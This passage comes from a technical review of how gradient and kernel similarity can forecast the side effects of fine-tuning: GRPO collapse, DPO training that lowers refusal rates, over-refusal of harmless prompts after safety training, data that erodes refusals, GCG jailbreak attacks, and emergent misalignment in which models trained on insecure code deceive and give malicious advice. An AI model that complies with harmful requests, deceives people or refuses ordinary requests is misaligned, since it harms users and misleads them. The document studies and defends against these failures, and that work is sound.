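The results have no error bars, and some of the benchmarks are small. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 35% to 47.5% on AMC, but its average on the other four benchmarks hardly changed. The size of the penalty reduction also matters, since one alternative setting left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty on every token of the wrong answers lowered that model's average to 40.0%, which is better evidence for the scores because it suggests that the choice of tokens matters.

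### What happens over a full run

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, follows the likelihood of correct answers through complete training runs. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights to answer questions using a search engine. All four models collapsed within 300 steps, with the reward dropping to zero.

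In the run the team describes in most detail, correct answers at first became no more likely, although the reward was rising. Between about steps 60 and 120, they became steadily less likely while the reward kept rising. Their likelihood then fell sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training broke down. When the team repeated the single-update test at points along a run, more than half of the questions showed a fall between steps 120 and 140.

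The formula suggests two reasons why using a search engine would make the problem worse. First, wrong answers often begin with a good search, which GRPO still penalises. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers had retrieved the same documents as a correct answer. Second, the model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after reading search results, because it would not have written those results itself. Lower probabilities mean larger residuals and stronger penalties, which reduce the probabilities further.

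To interrupt this cycle, Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that acts only when a search or answer with at least an average reward becomes less likely. The term prevented the collapse in all four models. With the 7B base model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks was 0.480, compared with 0.350 for GRPO's best checkpoint before the collapse. These results fit their explanation, but the term also slows changes to the model, which might stabilise training for other reasons. Other researchers have blamed the collapse on small differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model on them.

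These runs support the prediction that correct answers can lose probability under GRPO, but nobody forecast the collapse from the starting weights. The overlap between correct and wrong answers grew during training, and so did the residuals, so scores from the first step would have been out of date by step 120. Deng and colleagues suggest watching the likelihood of correct answers as an early warning, which would be useful but requires starting the run.

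### Why reinforcement learning makes answers more alike

Several groups had found that models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. Tomihari attributes this to the high similarity between a model's final features on different prompts. This similarity means that the representation part of the eNTK spreads the effect of rewarding a token in one context to almost every other context. The model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding them should make it more confident.

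His proof requires that these similarities are never negative, but he measured them only on 500 prompts after SFT. The prompts included no generated text, so the measurements do not cover contexts in the middle of an answer. He also leaves out the gradient part, which could counteract the effect.

Rewarding every sampled answer equally does not make a model more confident on average. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and both earn a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, sampling A raises A's logit by 0.3, and sampling B lowers it by 0.7. Since the model samples A 70% of the time, the average change in A's logit is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Confidence grows if A earns more than B, but if B earns more, the probabilities first move closer together.

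Confidence did grow in the experiments. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO for six epochs, using rewards from another model, and measured the entropy of Pythia's predictions for the first token of each answer. This entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability, fell steadily during training, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, gave similar results.

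He also split the training data by reward and trained on each part for one epoch. Average entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward data and 2.44 for the low-reward data. This fits his account, but the prompts in the two parts may have differed in other ways.

Some of the improvement in reward came from this concentration. When Tomihari sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the best one, the SFT model got closer to the GRPO model as the number of samples increased. The SFT model could already produce many of the good answers, but less often.

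This evidence does not establish that similar features cause the loss of diversity. A model that learns to prefer high-reward answers will often become more confident regardless of its features, and Tomihari did not measure how much of the change came from the representation part. A more direct test would compare many models to see whether those with more similar features lose diversity faster.

Results from SFT also do not always hold in reinforcement learning. When Tomihari trained the output matrix before the other weights in reinforcement learning, the reward rose faster in the second stage. But unlike in SFT, the matrix stayed almost the same size and the features changed as much as in ordinary training.

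Although both used GRPO, entropy fell in Tomihari's runs and rose in the search-engine runs before they collapsed. The formula allows either result. Rewarding a likely answer concentrates the probabilities, and penalising one spreads them out, as when penalising A in the four-answer example raised the probabilities of all the other answers. A forecaster could sample answers from the starting model, score them and calculate which effect will be larger at the first step. The larger effect can change as the model learns, because the rewards and the probabilities of the wrong answers both change.

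## Can training a model to refuse make it comply, or refuse too much?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it comply with requests it used to refuse, or make it refuse harmless ones. Similarity probably contributes to both failures. The model may start to comply when DPO is used to separate two answers that are too alike. It may refuse too much when SFT teaches it to refuse some prompts and the refusals spread to similar prompts.

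### How preferring "No" can favour "Yes"

When DPO trains a model to prefer "No" over "Never", the change in the features can favour "Yes", while the change in the last layer pushes "No" up. Razin and colleagues work out which effect is larger. They treat the final feature vector $h$ as something training can adjust directly. For one prompt with one-token answers and very small steps, the log-probability of the preferred answer then changes at a rate proportional to

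$$(1-p_{+}+p_{-})\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; \langle W_{+}-\bar{W},\; W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are their vectors in the last layer. $\bar{W}$ is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first term comes from training the last layer and is never negative, while the second comes from changing the features and can have either sign.

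On the scale of agreement used earlier, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is −0.5, and "No" is 0.5 below it. DPO moves the features up the scale, so the second term for "No" is −0.5. The first term is $0.5\,\|h\|^2$, so "No" becomes less likely whenever $\|h\|^2$ is below 1. If $\|h\|^2$ is 0.5, the rates are −0.25 for "No", −2.25 for "Never" and +1.25 for "Yes", so only "Yes" gains probability.

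Real token vectors have many dimensions, and the direction $W_+ - W_-$ has one part along the preferred token's vector and another perpendicular to it. For "No" (preferred) and "Never" in Gemma-2B, these parts have lengths 0.16 and 3.14. Training therefore moves the features in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector for "No", and any other tokens whose vectors point in that direction become more likely.

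These shifts did not always last. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gained about 0.40 in probability over the first five steps in all eight runs they counted. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space in front, which is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "No" and "Never" were each among the biggest early gainers in only one run out of five. The probability of "Sure" fell sharply at some point during training, as the previous table showed, but ended far higher than it started. A forecast of such a side effect therefore has to specify how long training will last.

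The formula uses only quantities that exist before a training step, so it could forecast which tokens will gain probability first. Razin and colleagues used it to explain shifts they had already observed.

### A similarity score for longer answers

For answers with several tokens, the calculation also depends on the hidden states, which are the final feature vectors at each position. Razin and colleagues summarise this part in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

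$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{-}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the equivalent for token $k'$ of the rejected answer. A higher score means the answers are more similar and the preferred one is more likely to lose probability.

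The CHES score simplifies the gradient forecast for DPO, in which the preferred answer loses probability if $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is greater than $\|g^+\|^2$. It is the difference between these two quantities, using only the last layer's gradients and setting the similarity between each pair of residuals to 1. Razin and colleagues found that just over 69% of these similarities were positive, so the score gives many token pairs the wrong sign. However, it can be calculated with one forward pass over the dataset, without computing gradients.

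Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal with two tokens, whose hidden states are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5. The table gives the score for three possible rejected answers. Every answer's first hidden state is (1, 0), because it comes from the prompt alone.

| Rejected answer | Hidden states | Sum | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
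| Another refusal | (1, 0), (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 − 5 = 2 | 0.50 |
| A harmful answer | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 − 5 = −4 | −1.00 |
| The preferred refusal with one more token | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0.08 |

By this score, the pair of refusals is risky to train on and the pair with a harmful answer is safe. The last row shows a weakness in the score. An answer identical to the preferred one would score 0, but adding a single token raises the score to 3, which is higher than the different refusal's score. The normalised version corrects for this by dividing the inner product by the product of the two answers' lengths in tokens, and the squared norm of the sum by the square of the preferred answer's number of tokens.

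### Does the score forecast displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested the score on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they scored every pair in samples from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They then formed five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group for one epoch of DPO.

On UltraFeedback, the order of the five groups by score exactly matched the order of their results in every model. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. A random ordering of five groups would be right one time in 120 for any one model. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss. These were forecasts, because the researchers calculated the scores before training.

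They compared CHES with two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two answers (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) and the inner product of their last hidden states. Pal and colleagues had linked small edit distances to displacement in controlled settings. Neither measure ranked the groups usefully. In almost every group the researchers chose by these measures, the preferred answers became more likely, and the few falls in likelihood were small.

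Length would have been a harder baseline to beat. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each extra token in a rejected answer usually raises the score. If all these inner products had the same value $c$, the score would be

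$$c\,n_{+}(n_{-}-n_{+})$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. It would then measure nothing but length. Longer rejected answers may well cause displacement, since DPO penalises more tokens. But a forecaster might do almost as well by counting tokens, and neither edit distance nor the last hidden states tests that possibility.

The score also can't predict where the lost probability will go. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any other answer's probability, but say it is hard to tell in general which kinds of answer will gain. They therefore studied refusals, where a judge can easily sort the answers into good and bad.

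### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The refusal experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues removed 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled answers and trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts.

They prepared the data as a developer might when trying to make such a model safer:

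1. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the model itself.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If there was one of each, they made the refusal the preferred answer. If both were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO for one epoch.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The models now answered some prompts that had originally produced two refusals. Other work had found that SFT on apparently harmless data can weaken refusals, but this training was meant only to strengthen them.

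For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. This is like the "No" and "Never" example, except that the opposite of a refusal is a harmful answer.

Some pairs contained two non-refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one harmful answer over another. These pairs don't explain the whole drop. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs of refusals and the pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases, about as much as they had on the full dataset. Choosing the preferred answer at random when both were of the same kind also made little difference.

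The researchers tried five learning rates for this training and used the largest that still lowered the loss, which was 50 times the rate in their earlier experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage.

They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, which raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, as other groups had proposed, also prevented the drop but raised the rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

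The filter kept only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. That is less than one batch of 32, so an epoch would be about one update, compared with 12 for the full dataset. Part of the benefit could therefore come from training less. A random 5% of the pairs would have been a useful control, but the comparison did not include one.

A simpler filter, keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, might also have worked. The low-scoring pairs tended to be of this kind. The judge had already identified such pairs when the researchers built the dataset, so this filter would require no hidden states. The score would be more useful for answers without such labels, such as two essays or two pieces of advice.

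Razin and colleagues discovered the fall in refusals by training the models, not by forecasting it. They then used a score calculated from the starting weights to find a subset of the training pairs that avoided the fall. The score predicts which pairs are dangerous, but the forecast that the model will start to comply came from an analogy with the "No" and "Never" runs.

Several other groups had also reported that preferred answers lose probability under DPO. Some had found that DPO worsened performance on maths and reasoning. Razin and colleagues interpret this as another harmful form of displacement, because few answers to a maths problem are correct, so the probability lost by a preferred answer will mostly go to wrong ones. These findings support displacement in general more strongly than its effect on refusals. The GRPO experiments described earlier provide some support for the method,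 because their token scores also used hidden states and identified many of the questions whose correct answers gained least. Razin and colleagues do not claim that refusal training usually backfires, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

The squeezing effect that Ren describes could add to the damage by moving probability to whatever output is already most likely. But in these models, the most likely answer to an unsafe prompt would usually be another refusal, so squeezing alone would not obviously produce compliance.

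### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A safety-trained model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) because the question resembles a request to kill an animal. Researchers call this over-refusal. Lu and colleagues studied it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

They first reproduced an existing safety-training method, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. They trained each model with SFT on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. But all three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

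These rates understate how far the tendency to refuse spread. Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability of a list of standard refusals, such as "I cannot", during training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. For a question about cutting jobs at a company, the total rose and fell with that for a harmful prompt.

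The one-step formula offers an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. If a model's gradients for "How do I kill a Python process?" are close to those for a murder request, learning to refuse the murder request will make it more likely to refuse the Python question too.

To measure the similarity, Lu and colleagues took 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful and 25 ordinary instructions. They used the approximation described earlier to estimate the eNTK between prompts for only the first token of the answer, then averaged the results for each combination of groups. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts stayed high and fairly stable throughout training.

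This stability suggests that safety training of this kind did not greatly change the relevant similarities, so a measurement from the starting weights would still have been informative at the end of training. However, averages can stay stable while individual pairs change, and the norm used here could stay the same while the entries of the eNTK changed.

The measurement explained a failure that researchers already knew about. Researchers could turn the measurement into a forecast by checking how similar each harmless prompt is to the harmful training prompts and predicting, before training the model, which harmless prompts it will refuse. Lu and colleagues reported averages for groups of prompts, which cannot show whether the most similar prompts were the ones the model later refused.

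A forecast would also have to include the ordinary instructions, which outnumbered the harmful prompts 20 to 1 and whose answers push the model towards helpful openings. Lu and colleagues found that the harmful-looking prompts were more similar to ordinary instructions than ordinary instructions were to one another, so this push should also affect how the model answers the harmful-looking prompts. Whether the model refuses a prompt depends on the balance between this push and the push towards refusal, and therefore on the residuals and the number of examples as well as the similarity. The norm has no sign, so it cannot be used to calculate this balance.

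### Separating the prompts before safety training

If similarity causes the spread, reducing the similarity before safety training should help. Lu and colleagues did this by adding a short stage of contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar internal activations to examples of the same kind and different activations to examples of different kinds. They used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, and 500 harmful prompts that they did not reuse in safety training.

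The extra stage acts on a layer near the middle of the network and leaves the later layers frozen. It pushes apart the activations of paired harmful and harmless prompts, most strongly when they are most alike, and has no effect on pairs that are already far enough apart. It took less than a minute for each model, compared with about 18 to 24 minutes for the safety training, which was otherwise unchanged.

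The table compares models trained with and without the extra stage. The first column of results averages four benchmarks of harmless prompts and leaves out XSTest, because its prompts were used in training. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated a model's answers to ordinary instructions better with the extra stage than without it.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Answers preferred |
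|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% to 88% | 72% to 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% to 88% | 95% to 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% to 92% | 93% to 91% | 46.0% |

Lu and colleagues give two different results for the smallest model on one benchmark, 83% and 93%, and the average here uses the lower one. They counted refusals with a keyword filter, but the new method also did better than ordinary safety training when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 judged the smallest model.

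Safety fell by one or two percentage points in the larger models and rose in the smallest. General ability fell somewhat more. Accuracy dropped by one or two points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by three to six on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. When the smallest model was trained for five epochs of contrastive learning instead of three, the share of its answers that the judge preferred fell to 44.3%.

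Adding harmless XSTest prompts directly to the safety-training data helped much less. It raised the average on the four benchmarks from 72% to 78% for Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged for the other two models. This fits the explanation, since a few extra examples of helpful answers oppose the push towards refusal but do not target the similarity that spreads it.

Two methods that adjust a model's activations while it runs, Surgical and SCANS, were stronger alternatives. Surgical matched the new method's 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the judge preferred its answers only 35.7% of the time. SCANS answered about 88% of the harmless prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but gave safe responses to only 65% of the harmful ones.

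When Lu and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement after contrastive learning, the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful had fallen substantially. But the harmless prompts in this measurement came from XSTest, and contrastive learning had trained on all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the measurement doesn't test whether the separation extends to new prompts. The better results on the other benchmarks suggest that it does.

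Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the activations must reduce the gradient similarity, but their proof relies on a false inequality, that the product of two vectors' lengths is no larger than their inner product, apart from a small error. In general, the product of the lengths is at least as large as the inner product. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an inner product of 0, but their lengths multiply to 1. The case for the link therefore depends on the experiments.

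Those experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the failure became less common. But contrastive learning changes the model's features as well as the gradient similarity. The model may refuse fewer harmless prompts because it has learned to recognise harmful ones, which would also lower the similarity. To separate these explanations, it could help to check, within one trained model, whether the prompts whose gradient similarity fell most are also the ones it stopped refusing. The largest model Lu and colleagues tested has 8 billion weights, and they would like to see their findings validated on larger ones.

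## Can gradients show which training data will damage safe behaviour?

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instructions can weaken its refusals, even if none of the training examples is harmful. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) tested whether gradients at the starting weights could identify the examples responsible, which would let a developer remove them before training.

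### Ranking harmless-looking data

They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta that complied with none of their 520 harmful test requests. The candidate examples came from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. A keyword filter first removed openly harmful examples and refusals.

They then compared each candidate's gradient with the average gradients of two small reference sets. Both sets contained the same harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with safe ones. A candidate ranked high if its gradient was more similar to the average for the harmful answers than to the average for the safe ones. They also tried ranking by similarity to the harmful answers alone.

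To test the rankings, they fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 100 examples each and gave each copy the same test requests. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 judged an answer fully harmful, averaged over five runs.

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest-ranked, both reference sets | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest-ranked, both reference sets | 3.8% | 17.5% |
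| Highest-ranked, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest-ranked, harmful answers only | 53.1% | 47.9% |

With both reference sets, the highest-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples (a rate of 65.8%). This was a true forecast, because the scores came from the starting weights and new training runs tested them. The ranking was less reliable at the bottom. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones, although the results varied widely between runs. Each run also had only 25 updates, so the gradients had little time to become outdated.

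### Why similarity to harmful answers was not enough

When the harmful answers were the only reference, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and nearly reversed on Dolly. He et al. suspect confounding factors but do not identify them.

The one-step formula suggests an explanation. Whether a model complies depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of complying and refusing, and a training example can change both. Suppose example P raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.3 and that of the refusal by 0.5, while example Q lowers them by 0.1 and 0.6. P then moves the gap 0.2 towards refusing, and Q moves it 0.5 towards complying, so Q is more dangerous. A score based only on similarity to the harmful answer ranks P as more dangerous, because only P makes that answer more likely. Subtracting the similarity to the refusal ranks them correctly.

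The measured similarities fit this explanation. Random examples had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04 with the harmful ones, so training on them should have made harmful answers slightly less likely. But the model began to comply with some harmful requests, which could happen if the probability of refusing fell even more.

The scores can rank examples but can't forecast how much damage a fine-tuning run will do. They use normalised gradients, which discard magnitude, and they don't account for the training recipe. For example, He et al. found that smaller batches tended to do more damage, an effect that a score calculated separately for each example can't show.

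### What kinds of example ranked high

With one set of harmful requests as the reference, 45 of the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples asked for a list. With another set, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

A simple rule about format might therefore work nearly as well as gradients. He et al. trained on 100 random list examples from Alpaca and got a harmful-answer rate of 39.4%. With 100 random maths examples, the rate was 56.3%, only about 10 percentage points below the gradient ranking. They also rewrote the answers in a random sample as lists, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so format causes much of the damage. They conjecture that refusals depend heavily on an answer's first few words, and that these examples teach the model to start its answers differently.

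The ranking contains information beyond format. GSM8K consists entirely of school maths problems, and its 100 highest-ranked examples gave a rate of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random examples and 19.4% for the lowest-ranked. The model's maths accuracy after fine-tuning was 19 to 21% in all three cases. A developer could therefore reduce the damage by avoiding highly ranked examples, without losing much of the data's benefit, although the random and lowest-ranked results again varied widely between runs.

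Rankings based on the model's final hidden states did slightly better on Alpaca, but worse on Dolly, and they ranked the GSM8K examples backwards.

The 100 Alpaca examples that ranked highest for Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged safe behaviour in other models. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the rate was 61.8% after fine-tuning on these examples and 28.8% after fine-tuning on random ones. The difference was smaller for Llama-3-8B (43.3% and 25.9%) and Gemma-7B (48.8% and 34.2%).

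### Screening a large dataset

Finding the 100 most damaging examples is easier than cleaning a whole dataset, because only the top of the ranking has to be right. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to clean Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They used several methods to remove 20% of it and trained four models on what remained, three times for each method. They then attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

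| Model | Nothing removed | Random removal | He and colleagues' criterion | Reddy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The criterion from He and colleagues did five or six points better than random removal for two of the models and made almost no difference for the others. The test was not an exact replication, because Reddy and colleagues drew their reference sets from a large and varied collection. He and colleagues had used a few requests on one subject, and they speculated that more variety would make the average noisier.

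Reddy and colleagues' own method reduced the success rate for every model, mostly without making the models less capable. It also did better than a language model that read each example and scored its safety. The gradients came from Qwen3 0.6B, a small model that had not trained on Tulu 3, so this too was a forecast. The method worked for larger models and other model families. To save compute, they used only the model's last four blocks of layers. Scoring the whole dataset then took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

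Their method compares examples only with unsafe answers, an approach that had failed for He and colleagues. Unlike He and colleagues, they divided the unsafe answers into clusters instead of averaging them all, used whole answers instead of just the opening words, and measured resistance to a deliberate attack instead of compliance with plain requests. Their experiments do not show which of these changes mattered.

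The filter also seems to have removed useful data. It discarded 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests, perhaps because those examples share a subject with the unsafe answers. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the dataset instead of 20%, the success rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 30.3% to 39.0%, which was slightly worse than with no filtering.

Maths examples also did not stand out as they had in the earlier experiments. The filter removed between 8% and 19% of each of three maths subsets, compared with 20% of the data overall. It removed maths problems solved with code more often when the code had failed to run. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and have not tested whether such examples cause harm.

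Gradient size may also be useful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that skips examples with unusually large or small gradients during fine-tuning and needs no reference sets. On Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 2.7 to 6.0% of the time, depending on how much data the method kept, compared with 11.8% for random selection and 16.6% for unfiltered training. The method calculates gradients as training proceeds, so it does not forecast from the starting weights. Other filters, including one from *DataShield* (2026), use internal activations instead of gradients. *DataShield* reports better results than its competitors in most settings.

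### Emergent misalignment

In all these experiments, the forecaster knew which behaviour to watch. Misbehaviour on subjects far from the training data is harder to anticipate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious advice, deceive people and express hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

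Their dataset had 6,000 coding requests, answered with code that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when they trained on 6,000 examples of secure code, or on the same insecure code when the requests gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching. This second result suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. But in the persona-subspace experiments described in the first section, models trained on the educational version gave more misaligned answers than those trained on the insecure version.

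The size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice and found that about 45% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of secure and insecure code, and the model's average "evil" score was only about 1 out of 100.

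### Telling two datasets apart

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients for the insecure and educational datasets in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before any training on either. The two datasets have identical answers and differ only in their requests. He used the gradients for one set of weights in the final attention layer. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. He concluded that the two datasets could push the model along opposing paths.

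The comparison shows that the starting model responds differently to the two kinds of request, but it is weaker evidence that training on them moves the model in opposite directions. Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If this was the average over both datasets, subtracting it would make the two groups look opposed even if they were nearly the same. For example, if the average gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, so training on either dataset would move the model in almost the same direction. Subtracting their shared average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

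Even a real difference between the datasets' gradients would not be enough to forecast emergent misalignment. Any consistent difference in the requests could separate the gradients, including one with no effect on safety, such as whether the user is a student or an engineer. Forecasting a change in behaviour also requires the inner product of the training gradients with the gradient of that behaviour, such as that of a deceptive answer to a question about relationships. Giordani did not calculate this inner product.

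He suggests that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training, so the pretrained model's behaviour returns. He found that the misaligned model and the pretrained model gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the safety-trained model gave it a much lower one. If he is right, the pretrained model could support a different kind of forecast by indicating which misbehaviour to expect. However, he made this comparison after the insecure-code training, so it has not yet been used to forecast misbehaviour.

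### Similarity before and after training

Reddy and colleagues measured the missing inner products for two models, using the same approximation as in their work on Tulu 3. They collected clearly misaligned answers from versions of each model trained on insecure code. They then calculated how similar the gradient of each insecure and secure code example was to the gradients of those answers. If insecure code causes the misalignment, its gradients should be more similar to those of the misaligned answers than secure code's gradients are.

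The table gives the AUROC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | At the starting weights | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 0.431 | 0.865 |

At the starting weights, insecure code was slightly more similar to the misaligned answers for Qwen, but slightly less similar for Mistral. With 6,000 examples of each kind, randomly sampling the code examples would produce differences of only about 0.01, so both results probably reflect something real about the gradients. But a forecaster would have learned little from the Qwen result and drawn the wrong conclusion from the Mistral one. Four smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models scored between 0.507 and 0.590 at their starting weights. The 7- and 14-billion-weight versions did slightly better than the 32-billion-weight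 one, but none did much better than guessing.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and broader harm appears only after the model has become misaligned. A change in the model's features during training would explain this. Their result is the most direct evidence so far that gradients at the starting weights can miss emergent misalignment.

The gradients could also differ simply because, by the second measurement, the models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Repeating the measurement on a model trained on secure code would help rule that out. The low scores at the starting weights could come from the approximation. Reddy and colleagues chose the last four blocks because those blocks worked well for predicting which maths problems a model would learn to solve, but the signs of future misalignment may lie in earlier layers.

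The result also depends on the choice of misaligned answers. When Reddy and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients for code with its gradients for Mistral's misaligned answers, the AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.247. By that measure, secure code looked far more dangerous than insecure code. This sensitivity is a serious problem because someone forecasting before training would have to write the misaligned answers without knowing what the trained model would say.

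### Sudden changes during training

A sudden rise in misaligned answers during training does not by itself rule out a forecast with a constant eNTK, because probabilities can change abruptly while logits change steadily. Suppose a misaligned answer's logit starts 6 below that of the only other answer and rises by 0.5 relative to it at every step. Its probability rises from 0.2% to 12% over the first eight steps, then to 88% over the next eight.

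The gap between the logits is more informative. If the eNTK stays constant, this gap should usually change more slowly as training continues, because the residuals shrink. A sudden acceleration without any increase in the learning rate would be a sign of feature change.

Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that misalignment can appear quickly. Training on 1% of their bad-advice data (about 4 updates at their batch size) caused little misalignment, but training on 5% (about 18 updates) caused about as much as the full dataset (about 370 updates). These results don't establish that the transition is abrupt, because they come from separate runs. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first ten updates, so the shorter run would never have reached the full learning rate.

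### Scores that need a trained model

Gradients have been more successful at identifying which examples cause emergent misalignment once a model has been trained. This is called data attribution, which estimates how adding, removing or reweighting particular examples would change a model's behaviour.

Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then used the trained model to score each example by how closely its gradient matched one that would make misaligned answers more likely. To check the scores, they removed part of the data and trained new models, with 12 runs for each condition. Removing a random 20% hardly changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

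The scores were informative throughout the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only the highest-scoring tenth of the data, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with a random tenth, and with the lowest-scoring tenth it was about 20 points lower. Cosine similarity worked nearly as well as a method that needs more computation and also estimates the curvature of the loss.

They also mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts and compared their gradient scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the gradient scores. Yet filtering by gradient scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's, so recognising bad advice is a different task from estimating how much damage it will do.

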